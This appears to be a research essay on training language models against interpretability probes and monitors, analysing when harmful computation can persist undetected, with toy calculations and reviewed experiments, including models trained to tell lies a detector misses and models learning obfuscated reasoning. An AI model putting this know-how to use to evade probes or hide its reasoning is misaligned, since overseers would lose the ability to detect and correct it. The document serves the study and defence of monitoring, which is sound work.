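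He and colleagues also point out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when its means on harmful and harmless texts are equal. For example, if a probe's raw scores are −1, −1 and 2 on three harmful texts and 0 on every harmless text, both means are 0. An alarm with a threshold of 1 still catches a third of the harmful texts and raises no false alarms. The theorem concerns average loss, but someone running a monitor may care more about the extremes.

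Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model trained by gradient descent under a linear constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They note that, in the worst case, the encoding could be like a cryptographic code that no practical method could break.

### A rotation that satisfies the rerouting loss

With a frozen probe, a single direction at right angles to w can carry information about harm on every text. Rerouting compares each token with its own template, the original activation, so a single direction is unlikely to be at right angles to all of them. But the change can depend on the activation. Take

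J(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) = (−h₂, h₁, −h₄, h₃)

This turns each pair of entries by 90 degrees, and for every h

h·Jh = −h₁h₂ + h₂h₁ − h₃h₄ + h₄h₃ = 0

For h = (3, 1, 2, 0), Jh is (−1, 3, 0, 2). The two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so if training replaced h with Jh, the rerouting loss would fall from 1 to 0. The same holds for any activation with an even number of entries.

An old probe with w = (1, 0, 0, 0) gave a score of 3 before the rotation and now gives −1. If it flagged positive scores, it now misses this text. The rotated probe Jw = (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 3 again. Since Jw·Jh = w·h for every probe and every text, a retrained linear probe can be exactly as accurate as the old one. A retrained nonlinear probe can be too, because applying J again and changing the sign gives back the original activation. The activations therefore keep all their information at zero loss.

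Something similar happens without any safety training. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared small language models with the same design but different random starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, on one model and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second model's activations less accurately than always predicting their average would have. Rotating those activations with one fitted matrix restored almost all of the accuracy. However, each model was trained from scratch, whereas rerouting starts from a trained model and has to preserve most of its behaviour.

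### What limits this escape

The retain loss penalizes the rotation on harmless text. Jh is perpendicular to h and has the same length, so the distance between them is √2 times the length of h, or about 5.3 in the example. A model that kept both losses low would therefore need the kind of internal classifier that Roger described.

Later layers create a second difficulty, because they read the activation with weights trained for the old coordinates. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that a whole transformer with a common type of normalization can be rotated without changing what it does. The residual stream runs through the whole network, so every matrix that writes to it, starting with the first embedding, must write in rotated coordinates, and every matrix that reads from it, up to the output, must undo the rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023),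 in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model with a random rotation, and its loss hardly changed.

Rerouting does not allow this, since the same weights must still process harmless activations in the old coordinates. In the main experiments of Zou and colleagues, the adapters stop at layer 20, the last layer where the loss applies. Between layers 10 and 20, the adapters could in principle undo J and then reapply it. Above layer 20, the original weights would receive Jh and process it as if it were h.

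*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) shows that a language model can still predict text badly when its activations have the right geometry but the wrong coordinates. Han trained a corrupted model until its activations almost perfectly matched the intact model's on a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still between 100 and 10,000 times that of the intact model. Training on the intact model's outputs instead brought the perplexity back to nearly normal.

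If rerouting led to J at layer 20, a new probe could read everything, but the model's later layers could make little use of it. That would be nearly the reverse of what critics of training against monitors fear.

The adapters also make J an unlikely outcome. An adapter of rank 16 can change the output of its matrix along at most 16 directions. Two matrices in each layer write directly to the stream, so the adapters on them, across 21 layers, cover at most 672 directions, while J changes all 4,096. (This isn't a strict limit, because the other adapters alter what the original weights write.)

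A smaller change would also satisfy the loss. In the example, replacing only the first entry of (3, 1, 2, 0) gives (−5/3, 1, 2, 0), which is also at right angles to the original. The other three entries don't change, so any later layer that uses only those entries gets the same values, apart from rescaling.

Real activations may make this easier, because a few of their entries are often much larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues cite earlier work that found entries up to 20 times larger than any other. Suppose one entry is 20 and a hundred others are 1. Changing the 20 to −5 brings the cosine to zero without changing the other hundred. After the usual rescaling, those hundred entries would reach the next layer twice as large, but in the same proportions to one another.

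If the smaller entries contain information about harm, this change leaves it there. That would be retention, and the old probe might even keep working. The change could still ruin the output, because later layers may depend on the large entries. The algebra shows that the loss permits both this change and the rotation, but only examining trained models can show which of them training produces, if either.

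### Constant targets and targets that carry information

RMU's target, c·u, specifies the whole activation vector. If the activation at the targeted layer equalled c·u at every position of every hazardous text, neither the later layers nor any probe at or above that layer could distinguish two hazardous texts of the same length.

This argument holds only if the activations match the target at every position, because attention in later layers could copy information from any token that kept its original activation. The match must also be exact. The real activation is c·u + e, where e is the remaining error, which depends on the text. RMU's loss is the average of ‖e‖². If training shrinks every error to a tenth of its length, the loss falls by a factor of 100, but a probe with weights ten times as large gives the same ranking as before, so its AUROC does not change. A low RMU loss is therefore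 weak evidence that the information has gone, though later layers with fixed weights may no longer be able to use what is left.

A loss with an input-dependent target preserves the information that the target contains. If Irpan and colleagues' consistency training reached zero loss, a probe trained beforehand would give a prompt the same score with or without the jailbreak, at the layers and tokens the loss covers. If the request itself is harmful, the activations would still show this as clearly as before, which makes this target unusually compatible with monitoring.

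The retain loss also has a target of this kind, so where the loss reaches zero, existing probes raise the same number of false alarms on harmless text as before.

### Losses on the output

Latent adversarial training computes its loss from the model's answer, so it allows any change to h that later layers compensate for. This includes the rotation of a whole network. If Q is the rotation, the later layers apply its inverse before reading, so a perturbation δ has the effect that its rotated version Q⁻¹δ would have had on the original network. The two have the same length. The adversary may choose any δ up to length ε, so it has the same options in both networks and the worst case is equally bad. (The clipping that Casper and colleagues used breaks the symmetry a little.)

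Ordinary refusal training and RL with a probe on a frozen copy also have this blind spot. None of these methods explicitly penalizes the drift that can make old probes fail. But these losses don't push the model towards a rotation, and its activations may well stay close to the original coordinates during a short training run.

### Layers, tokens and texts the loss does not cover

The calculations so far concern the activations that a loss covers. A network also has activations at other layers and tokens, and on texts that were not in the training data.

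A probe penalty at layer 20 requires the component along w to be small there, but layer 21 can add it back to the stream if the signal survives in another direction. The penalty neither rewards nor prevents this. Rerouting usually covers two layers, which leaves fewer places for this to happen. When Zou and colleagues used rerouting on a model that also takes images, they applied the loss only at layer 16 and put adapters only in layers 14 to 16, so the new behaviour had to arise within those three layers.

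The choice of tokens matters too. If a loss covers only the model's answer, the activations on the user's request can keep all the information about the request, and attention can bring that information into the answer at a later layer. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both the user's text and the answer, and considered this more robust. They compared rerouting with harmfulness probes trained only on response tokens.

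A loss of zero on every training text does not guarantee anything about other texts. How far the change in activations carries over to them depends on what the network learned. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was robust in the category it was trained on, and its robustness in the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

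Erasure has the same limit. He et al. stress that it makes the means exactly equal only on the data used to compute them, so a probe may still find a difference in new data.

### Detecting a feature and causing behaviour

A probe finds a direction that correlates with harmful text, but the model may use a different direction to make its decision. For example, a probe for harmful requests might have learned to detect their hostile tone, while the model might use something else to decide whether to comply.

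Researchers can test this by deleting a component from the activation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Adding the direction is a weaker test, because a large enough push along a direction that is only correlated with the behaviour can also change the output. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The effect on its word predictions was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although earlier work had found that probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. So a probe may work best at a different layer from the one where the information matters most.

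Linear directions can still matter a great deal. Erasing this information at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69.

Suppose the later layers make the model comply with a harmful request when v·h is large, and a frozen probe's score is w·h. If v is perpendicular to w, the penalty can lower the score by any amount without affecting compliance. Lowering the score also lowers compliance when v is parallel to w, at least while the later layers stay the same.

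Most real cases probably lie in between. With w = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), lowering the first entry of h by 2 reduces v·h by 1.2. Raising the second entry by 1.5 restores v·h without changing the probe's score. If v is closer to w, such as (0.96, 0.28), the second entry has to rise by about 6.9. Keeping the behaviour therefore takes a larger change when the probe is nearly parallel to v, but it is still possible. Training favours this second change only if some other term rewards the behaviour.

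Rerouting doesn't single out v either. It requires the activation as a whole to change direction, which may or may not change the component along v. At zero loss, RMU would give v·h the same value on every hazardous text, so compliance could no longer depend on the request in the text.

Latent adversarial training acts on whatever determines the answer, including v. Changing the activations along a direction that only indicates harm and plays no part in the answer does not affect the loss. A probe that reads such a direction should therefore still largely work after this training, unless the activations drift for other reasons.

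## The Goodhart argument, premise by premise

A blind set shows only that a harmful computation could continue without raising the loss. Critics of training on interpretability tools expect this to happen, usually citing Goodhart's law, which is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, more specifically expected any statistical regularity to collapse once somebody used it for control.

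In this form, Goodhart's law would count against every proxy used in training, so it can't show any particular problem with using activations. Nanda points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that everything developers do in training puts pressure on some proxy for the behaviour they want, including ordinary training on a model's answers.

### Four ways a measure can fail

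In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They write G for the true goal and M for the measure, and imagine a regulator who accepts only states where M is above some threshold. For a probe penalty, G would be the absence of a harmful computation, and M would be higher when the probe score is lower.

In the regressional variant, M is G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance, a state with M = 4 has an expected G of 2, so M overstates the progress but G still improves on average. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that the original law was about this variant. It is a mild problem for a probe, because penalizing a detector that made only random mistakes of this kind would still reduce harm on average.

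El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, that is, on the size of the rarest errors. When extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal or even harmful. A probe's AUROC on typical texts provides little information about such errors.

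The extremal variant arises when optimization moves a system outside the range where the relation between M and G was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Developers fit a probe to the original model's activations, and training may move those activations to a region where the probe had no examples. Target losses have the same weakness. Rerouting relies on the assumption that an activation at right angles to the original no longer supports the harmful answer. That assumption is plausible for an arbitrary rotation, but it fails for the one in the previous section if the later layers learn to undo that rotation.

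In the causal variant, the regulator intervenes in the system instead of selecting among its states. For example, a teacher who changes the grades raises M without anybody learning anything. A gradient through a frozen probe works much like this, because it acts on the component along w whether or not the harmful computation changes. A probe reward, which makes low-scoring texts more likely, is closer to selection, so the regressional and extremal variants describe it better.

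The adversarial variant involves an agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively objects that this variant is defined in terms of agents, while the others are mostly statistical. This matters here because gradient descent has no goals. The adversarial variant would apply to a model that understood its own training and acted to keep that training from changing its goals, which is a separate danger.

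In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the bounty, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The formula is useful even without an agent, because an objective with a detector penalty has the same form, a task reward minus λ times a score. The result depends heavily on what the task reward favours.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that training relocates harmful computation needs more than Goodhart's law. Its usual form rests on four premises:

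1. The loss has a blind set in which the harmful computation can continue.
2. Something else in the objective rewards the harmful computation.
3. Moving the computation into the blind set costs less than giving it up.
4. Gradient descent finds the move.

If all four hold, developers should expect a model that is about as harmful as before and harder to monitor.

The easiest premise to grant is that a blind set exists, since the formulas in the previous section establish this for every loss considered there (RMU's would disappear only at an exact match with its target). In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes allows that interpretability might one day be thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, but he calls this a long shot. Whether the other premises hold depends much more on the training run.

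### What each outcome costs

Suppose a model has a harmful behaviour, and training adds a penalty of λ to the loss as long as a detector picks it up. Removing the behaviour would raise the rest of the loss by a, while relocating it to where the detector misses it would raise the rest of the loss by b. Training that reached the lowest total loss would relocate the behaviour if b were less than both a and λ.

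| Situation | Give up (a) | Relocate (b) | Keep visible (λ) | Cheapest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | Relocation |
| Penalty ten times larger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 | Relocation |
| A regularizer adds 0.5 to b | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | Giving up |
| Nothing rewards the behaviour | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Giving up |

A larger penalty makes no difference in the second row because the penalty doesn't apply to the relocated behaviour. In practice, relocation may be incomplete. If the detector still catches the relocated behaviour half the time, relocation has a loss of 0.1 + 0.5λ, which exceeds 0.4 once λ is above 0.6. A strong penalty therefore helps only if the detector is hard to evade completely.

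The regularizer in the third row has to penalize relocating the harmful behaviour without also penalizing giving it up. A common regularizer penalizes departures from a reference model's outputs. If the reference model behaves well and RL would introduce the harmful behaviour, this regularizer penalizes harmful outputs whether or not a probe detects them, which could supply the extra 0.5. But if the reference model already misbehaves, relocating the behaviour leaves the outputs unchanged and adds no penalty, while giving it up changes them, so the regularizer would favour relocation.

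Nobody can measure a and b in a real network, and they will change during training. The model still helps clarify what people disagree about, because most arguments over training on activations are about how large a or b is.

### Whether anything rewards the harm

Representation Rerouting has no term that makes harmful answers more likely, so the premise that training rewards the penalised behaviour fails. Removing the behaviour has no downside except side effects on harmless text, and moving it to other representations has no added benefit. The premise holds when a detector penalty is added to RL on a task where the model can cheat, because cheating raises the reward.

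Training on chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before answering, provides some evidence for this distinction. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes the results of Kaufmann and colleagues, who split the reward into a term for the final output and a term for the chain of thought. Before training, they classified the two terms as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They predicted that only conflicting terms would make the reasoning harder to monitor, and found that such terms did so and were also difficult to optimize. The same logic applies to activations, though they differ from written reasoning. Rerouting's two terms conflict only where harmless text relies on the same activations as harmful text.

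Any information about harm that remains after rerouting should therefore mostly be information that training left in place. The rerouting loss stops pushing at 90 degrees, and no term penalises whatever information is left. The retain loss may even preserve some of it. A probe may therefore find harmful content after training even though no part of the training favoured hiding it.

Later training can restore the missing premise. Fine-tuning on harmful examples does so directly, because it rewards the answers that rerouting disrupted. RL does so whenever misbehaviour earns reward, for example if a model can pass a coding test by special-casing it. Training for helpfulness might do so less obviously, if a developer tries to reduce excessive refusals by rewarding detailed answers to questions that sound dangerous.

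But it matters a lot whether the rerouting loss is still part of the objective. Suppose a developer finishes rerouting, drops its loss and then starts RL. In the cost model, λ is now 0, so keeping the behaviour visible carries no penalty, while relocating it still carries a penalty of b. The behaviour may well return (harmless fine-tuning was enough to undo circuit breakers in O'Brien and colleagues' models), but this training doesn't favour hiding it. If the developer instead keeps the rerouting loss running during RL that rewards harm, the reward favours keeping the behaviour and the loss penalises leaving it where it was. The same argument would then apply to rerouting as to a probe penalty.

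Alternating between the two stages creates a similar risk, depending on the choice of reference model. If every rerouting stage uses the original model's activations as the reference, the loss is already zero for a behaviour that RL has rebuilt with activations at right angles to them. Using the latest model as the reference would catch this behaviour, because the angle between its activations and the reference would start at zero, and the loss would no longer be zero.

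### What it costs to move

Nanda's main argument is that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, so how robust an intervention must be depends on the alternatives to breaking it. If breaking the intervention is the only way to do well on the task, it has to be very robust. If there is another solution that the developers would be happy with, the intervention only has to be "more robust than that alternative is dispreferred". In the notation above, b must exceed a, and a may be small.

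His example is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method he and colleagues published in 2025. It addresses fine-tuning that teaches a model more than the developer intended. For instance, models trained to write code with security holes can become broadly misaligned and give harmful advice in response to unrelated questions.

CAFT begins by looking for the unwanted concept in the model's activations, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and with sparse autoencoders. For this search, the researchers used only the training data or the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts, with no examples of the harmful advice. They read the texts that most activated each direction and picked the directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts, such as crime, violence or secrets. Then they fine-tuned the model again while deleting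 the activations' components along these directions, as ReFAT does with the refusal direction, so the gradient has no component along them either.

A penalty would push the activations away from the concept, whereas CAFT makes the concept useless for lowering the loss during training. Encoding the concept in a disguised form would lower the loss only if using the concept helped the model fit the training data.

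Using directions from principal component analysis, CAFT reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer insecure examples at the same level of insecure coding, so training on fewer such examples does not explain the result. Directions chosen by researchers also worked better than random directions or the top ones.

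The researchers also built multiple-choice tasks with a misleading shortcut that worked on every training example. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but a link between gender and profession pointed to the same answer. When the researchers reversed the link in testing, models given ordinary fine-tuning often scored near 0%. CAFT raised accuracy to nearly 100% in some cases, and this time sparse autoencoders did better. CAFT failed on a task that combined questions about subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't isolate the two grammatical concepts. They also warn that the model may still use a concept through directions they didn't delete.

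In both settings, a was small because the data allowed another solution. A model can write insecure code without being generally malicious, and it can answer by grammar without using the stereotype. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives an example in which a is large. A model trains on arithmetic written in pirate slang, and the developer wants it to learn only the arithmetic. Every training text contains the slang, so a model that doesn't learn it predicts the text badly. Goodfire reports that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the slang by another route. The company's rule is not to fight backpropagation. Goodfire says some algorithms do separate the arithmetic from the slang, but the essay doesn't explain how they work, and the company has a commercial interest in their success.

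A post on the forum LessWrong makes the danger depend on b as well. Its author asks how far a model can disguise a feature without sabotaging its own thinking, and how strongly training favours having that feature. A linear probe trained against shutdown avoidance looks bad on both counts if the probe reads only one of many possible encodings and avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. A method that captured the deep structure of the model's thinking would be much more likely to work if it were used early in training, against a behaviour the model doesn't need. The author advises asking for a "coherent story" about why the features are harder to disguise than the behaviour is to give up, and expects that most people who train on interpretability won't have one.

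CAFT and the pirate example support this framing. For rerouting, b is hard to estimate because changing one large entry of an activation may be enough to satisfy the loss. The stronger reason to expect little relocation is still that a is close to zero.

Developers could also try to raise b deliberately. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested recomputing the probe from labelled examples at each step, letting the gradient run through that calculation, and adding a term that rewards the probe's accuracy, such as the distance between the average activations on honest and dishonest texts. Rotating all the activations together would not change this distance, so it would not hide the distinction from the probe. The commenter recognized that a model could still encode the distinction nonlinearly, but doubted that training would produce such an encoding.

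### How gradient descent reaches a hiding place

The cost model compares end points, while gradient descent takes small steps and stops when the gradient disappears. A toy model with two numbers shows the difference. Let k be the strength of a harmful computation and u how strongly it registers on a probe. Both start at 1, u can't fall below 0 and k can't rise above 1. The loss is

u·k − 0.4·k

where the first term is the penalty and the second is the task's reward for the harmful computation. With very small steps, u falls at rate k and k falls at rate u − 0.4. The quantity k² − (u − 0.4)² then stays constant, at its starting value of 0.64. The computation weakens to 0.8 while u falls to 0.4. After that the reward outweighs the penalty and k grows again, reaching 0.89 when u hits 0 and returning to 1 afterwards. The probe now reports nothing and the behaviour is back at full strength.

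If we remove the reward, k and u shrink to zero together, as the cost model predicts. But if u is easier to alter than k, u reaches zero first. This seems likely when u depends on one direction and k on a computation spread over many layers. If u changes four times as fast as k, for example, 4k² − u² stays constant, and k is still 0.87 when u reaches 0. The penalty is then zero, so k stops shrinking.

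A harmful computation can survive in the blind set even when nothing rewards it, because the penalty can reach zero before training removes the computation. This may be what happened in the frozen-probe experiments of 2026, where no term rewarded harmful answers and the models kept giving them. The premise about reward is therefore less essential than the usual argument suggests. Without a reward, nothing rebuilds a computation that training has damaged, but training still has to damage it. Rerouting apparently does damage it, since harmful answers from rerouted models usually break down or turn into refusals.

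Retraining the probe resets u to 1 in the toy model. In the version with a reward, a developer who retrains as soon as u reaches 0 lowers k² by 0.2 each time, and the fifth probe eliminates the behaviour. If the developer waits, k has time to recover and the retraining makes no progress. Nanda worries that regular retraining produces models no probe can read, but concedes that it would probably make the technique more effective. The toy model rules out that outcome by assuming that a new probe always works.

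RL can lead to undetected deception in a different way. In Byrnes's brain-like design, no gradient from the reward undermines the interpretability tool, but he qualifies this in a later footnote. The system might already have two plans for deceiving people, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. No gradient would create the undetected plan, but if it ever occurs by chance, the reward makes it more frequent. The system could also reach that plan step by step, starting from a partial version that earns some reward.

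The usual RL objective, which subtracts β times the divergence from a reference model, makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. Its optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model's responses are openly harmful with probability 0.5, harmless with probability 0.499 and harmful in a disguised way with probability 0.001. Using the values from the first row of the table, openly harmful responses score 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, harmless ones 0, and disguised ones 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. With β = 0.1, the optimal model is harmless about 96% of the time and disguises harm about 4% of the time. With β = 0.03, it disguises harm 98% of the time. If disguised responses had started with a probability of exactly zero, the optimal model would never produce them, whatever the value of β.

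Real language models assign some probability to almost every text, but often so little that training never samples it. RL can therefore miss an existing way to evade the monitor, while gradient descent through a probe might find it in a few steps.

### Interpretability as a held-out test

Some critics would object even if relocation were rare. They want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, one that developers don't train against. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, called this the central idea. If developers train on behaviour, they can check the chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable, the activations. If they train directly on activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the obvious possibility is that the activations now disguise it, and developers have nothing further to check.

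*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* includes a calculation by Matt MacDermott that shows what a held-out test is worth. A developer has a list of training ideas, and 90% of them produce misaligned models. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a very small change to the weights would let a misaligned model pass. If the developer adds the test to the loss, MacDermott expects that the models will pass it and only 10% will be aligned, as before. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

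0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The second policy takes between five and six training runs on average, which would be very expensive for a frontier model. The comparison also assumes that training against the test produces no additional aligned models. If training against the test made 60% of models aligned, it would be the better policy, although the developer could no longer learn anything from the test. MacDermott's example uses a test that is trivially easy to circumvent, so it assumes a very low b.

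Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. In early 2026, he also doubted that there was much of a test to protect. He knew of no lie detector that he trusted, and thought that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its pre-release reports was still experimental. This second reply is weaker now that Anthropic runs production monitors that read activations.

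They also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has shown that it causes obfuscation, and thinks they should instead have to show first that it doesn't. Nanda answers that demonstrating obfuscation would be easy and that he would probably give the task to a junior researcher, but he would also want to know whether the damaged tool had been useful. His view seems right for research on small models, where a broken probe harms nobody, but Schoen's fits deciding whether to use a method on a frontier model, where the developer may not get another chance to find out what the probe would have caught.

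Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and for the final test. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run at every step, such as sparse autoencoders. The final test can use slower tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles or automated interpretability agents. Goodfire admits that many tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent the test can be.

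The objection applies to circuit breakers only in part. Rerouting doesn't train against a harm probe, so it doesn't make any particular test unreliable by turning it into a training target. Researchers can also check its main aim without a probe, by attacking the model and reading its answers. Its training data are about harmful requests, so a probe for deception should be less likely to fail than a probe for harmfulness. Nanda similarly guesses that it matters a lot which behaviour the training targets. He sees little danger in using activations to teach a model better coding style, but thinks using them against reward hacking might damage the detection of deception in general. Still, rerouting changes the activations that all of these probes use.

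Leaving a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that models trained only against a monitor of their outputs can still learn to write reasoning that hides bad behaviour. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize to safe-looking reasoning. And because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The same effect in activations may explain why Wehner and Fritz's probes did worse after training with a text classifier than after training with a probe. A developer relying on a held-out probe therefore has to retest it on labelled examples from the trained model, whichever kind of loss the training used.

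## Experiments that trained models against detectors

An experiment's design shows whether a loss has a blind set and whether anything rewards the harmful behaviour, but only the results can show whether the relocation argument's premises about cost and gradient descent also hold. Experiments with detectors have varied what else the training rewarded and whether shifting the model's activations could lower the penalty. Every detector in the table had some kind of blind set.

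| Experiment | Role of the detector | Did anything else reward the behaviour? | Could shifted activations lower the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg | Adversary in the loss | Not directly | Yes |
| Wehner and Fritz, preference training | Picked the training pairs | No | No |
| Prasad and colleagues | Supplied a reward from a frozen copy | No | No |
| Cundy and Gleave | Influenced the labels | Yes, labels favoured undetected lies | No |
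| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | Frozen probe in the loss | Yes, the model imitated toxic comments | Yes |
| Wong and colleagues | Lowered the reward, reading the model's own activations | Yes, cheating earned full reward | Yes, but without a gradient through the probe |

### Attributes that survive an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on 166,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that random guessing would identify the author's race half the time. When they trained without an adversary, a classifier fitted to the trained network's activations identified race with 64.5% accuracy for the sentiment network and 71.5% for the mention network.

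When they trained the sentiment network with an adversary, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around chance, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The network still held some of the information, because a fresh classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. In the mention network, a fresh classifier reached 63.1%. Adversarial training had removed nearly 60% of the above-chance signal from the sentiment network and nearly 40% from the mention network. Gender and age became only slightly harder to predict, with accuracy falling from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age.

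The adversary probably did worse than the fresh classifier because it lagged behind the changing encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. These changes helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) found much the same in most of its seven datasets. For a network that classified photos as indoor or outdoor scenes, adversarial training cut a new classifier's accuracy at naming the exact type of scene from 31.0% to 12.6%, compared with 1.4% for guessing. For a network that predicted gender from faces, accuracy at identifying the person fell only from 33.7% to 30.2%. Giving the adversary more weight did not reliably lower the classifier's accuracy, and on two datasets it made the attribute easier to predict.

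Networks evidently encode a lot of information that their training doesn't require, which explains many of these results without supposing that the networks hide information from the adversary. Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. A new classifier could still use the activations on test images to distinguish four races with about 61% accuracy, almost as high as for a network trained on all four.

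Elazar and Goldberg's results on two tasks support the same conclusion. If a network kept racial information because it was useful, removing it should lower accuracy on the task. The adversary lowered accuracy on sentiment from 67.4% to 64.7% but did not lower accuracy on mentions. Yet more of the racial information survived in the mention network. This is only one comparison, and the mention network started with more of that information.

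### Detectors in training that does not reward the behaviour

In Wehner and Fritz's preference training, a detector sorted the responses before training began, and no term favoured toxic text. The original model gave toxic responses to 23% of the test prompts. The results after training were:

| Judge of the training pairs | Toxic responses | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
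|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

There was little sign of evasion, and the single probe used as the judge still had an AUROC of 0.977. The relocation argument gives no reason to expect evasion here, because training did not reward toxicity and a shift in activations could not change the labels.

The argument doesn't predict the drop to 0.770 after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe uses, while training on a text classifier's preferences does not. This is hard to reconcile with the loss, which contains no probe scores in either case. Either the probe and the classifier picked pairs that differ in an important way, or the gap is mostly noise. Each result comes from one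 run, and a model that is toxic 11% of the time produces few toxic examples for testing a probe. Wehner and Fritz also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the probe-trained model stopped processing toxic content or kept processing it while writing harmless text.

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT for 360 steps with rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the model. They report 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims), but most of this reduction depends on inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it. Of the 58 points, 35 come from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate after corrections are inserted, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The remaining 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims without corrections. It made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not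 achieve this by saying less.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. They conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but say more training could change this.

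Prasad and colleagues' result is good evidence that a fairly long RL run need not break probes as a side effect. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a model would gain by evading them. With the frozen copy, the model gained nothing by shifting its activations, and nothing rewarded false claims for their own sake. A false correction that fooled the probe would still have earned a reward, so there was a blind set in the text. However, they multiplied the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and relevance, which ruled out some of the easier ways to exploit it.

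### Evasion through the text

Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies. Their dataset has about 65,000 dialogues, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to a question about facts in the prompt. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the dialogues and varied its threshold, which changes the share of lies it catches. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting labels.

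How often the models lied depended heavily on the training algorithm. In on-policy training, the model samples its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Models trained this way lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, one such model lied only 8% of the time. DPO is off-policy, which means that the model learns from a fixed set of answers instead of sampling its own. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

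Some arithmetic shows that the on-policy models did more than lie indiscriminately. The labels valued an undetected lie at 2 and a detected one at −1, so if the detector catches a share t of lies, a typical lie is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This exceeds 1, the value of a truthful answer, only if t is below one third. At t = 0.7, a typical lie is worth −0.1, so a model that told typical lies would do much worse than an honest one. The deceptive models must have learned to tell mostly lies that the detector misses, and Cundy and Gleave found that they did. The DPO models' deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often lies were labelled as preferred. These models seem to have learned the labellers' average preference but not which lies the detector misses.

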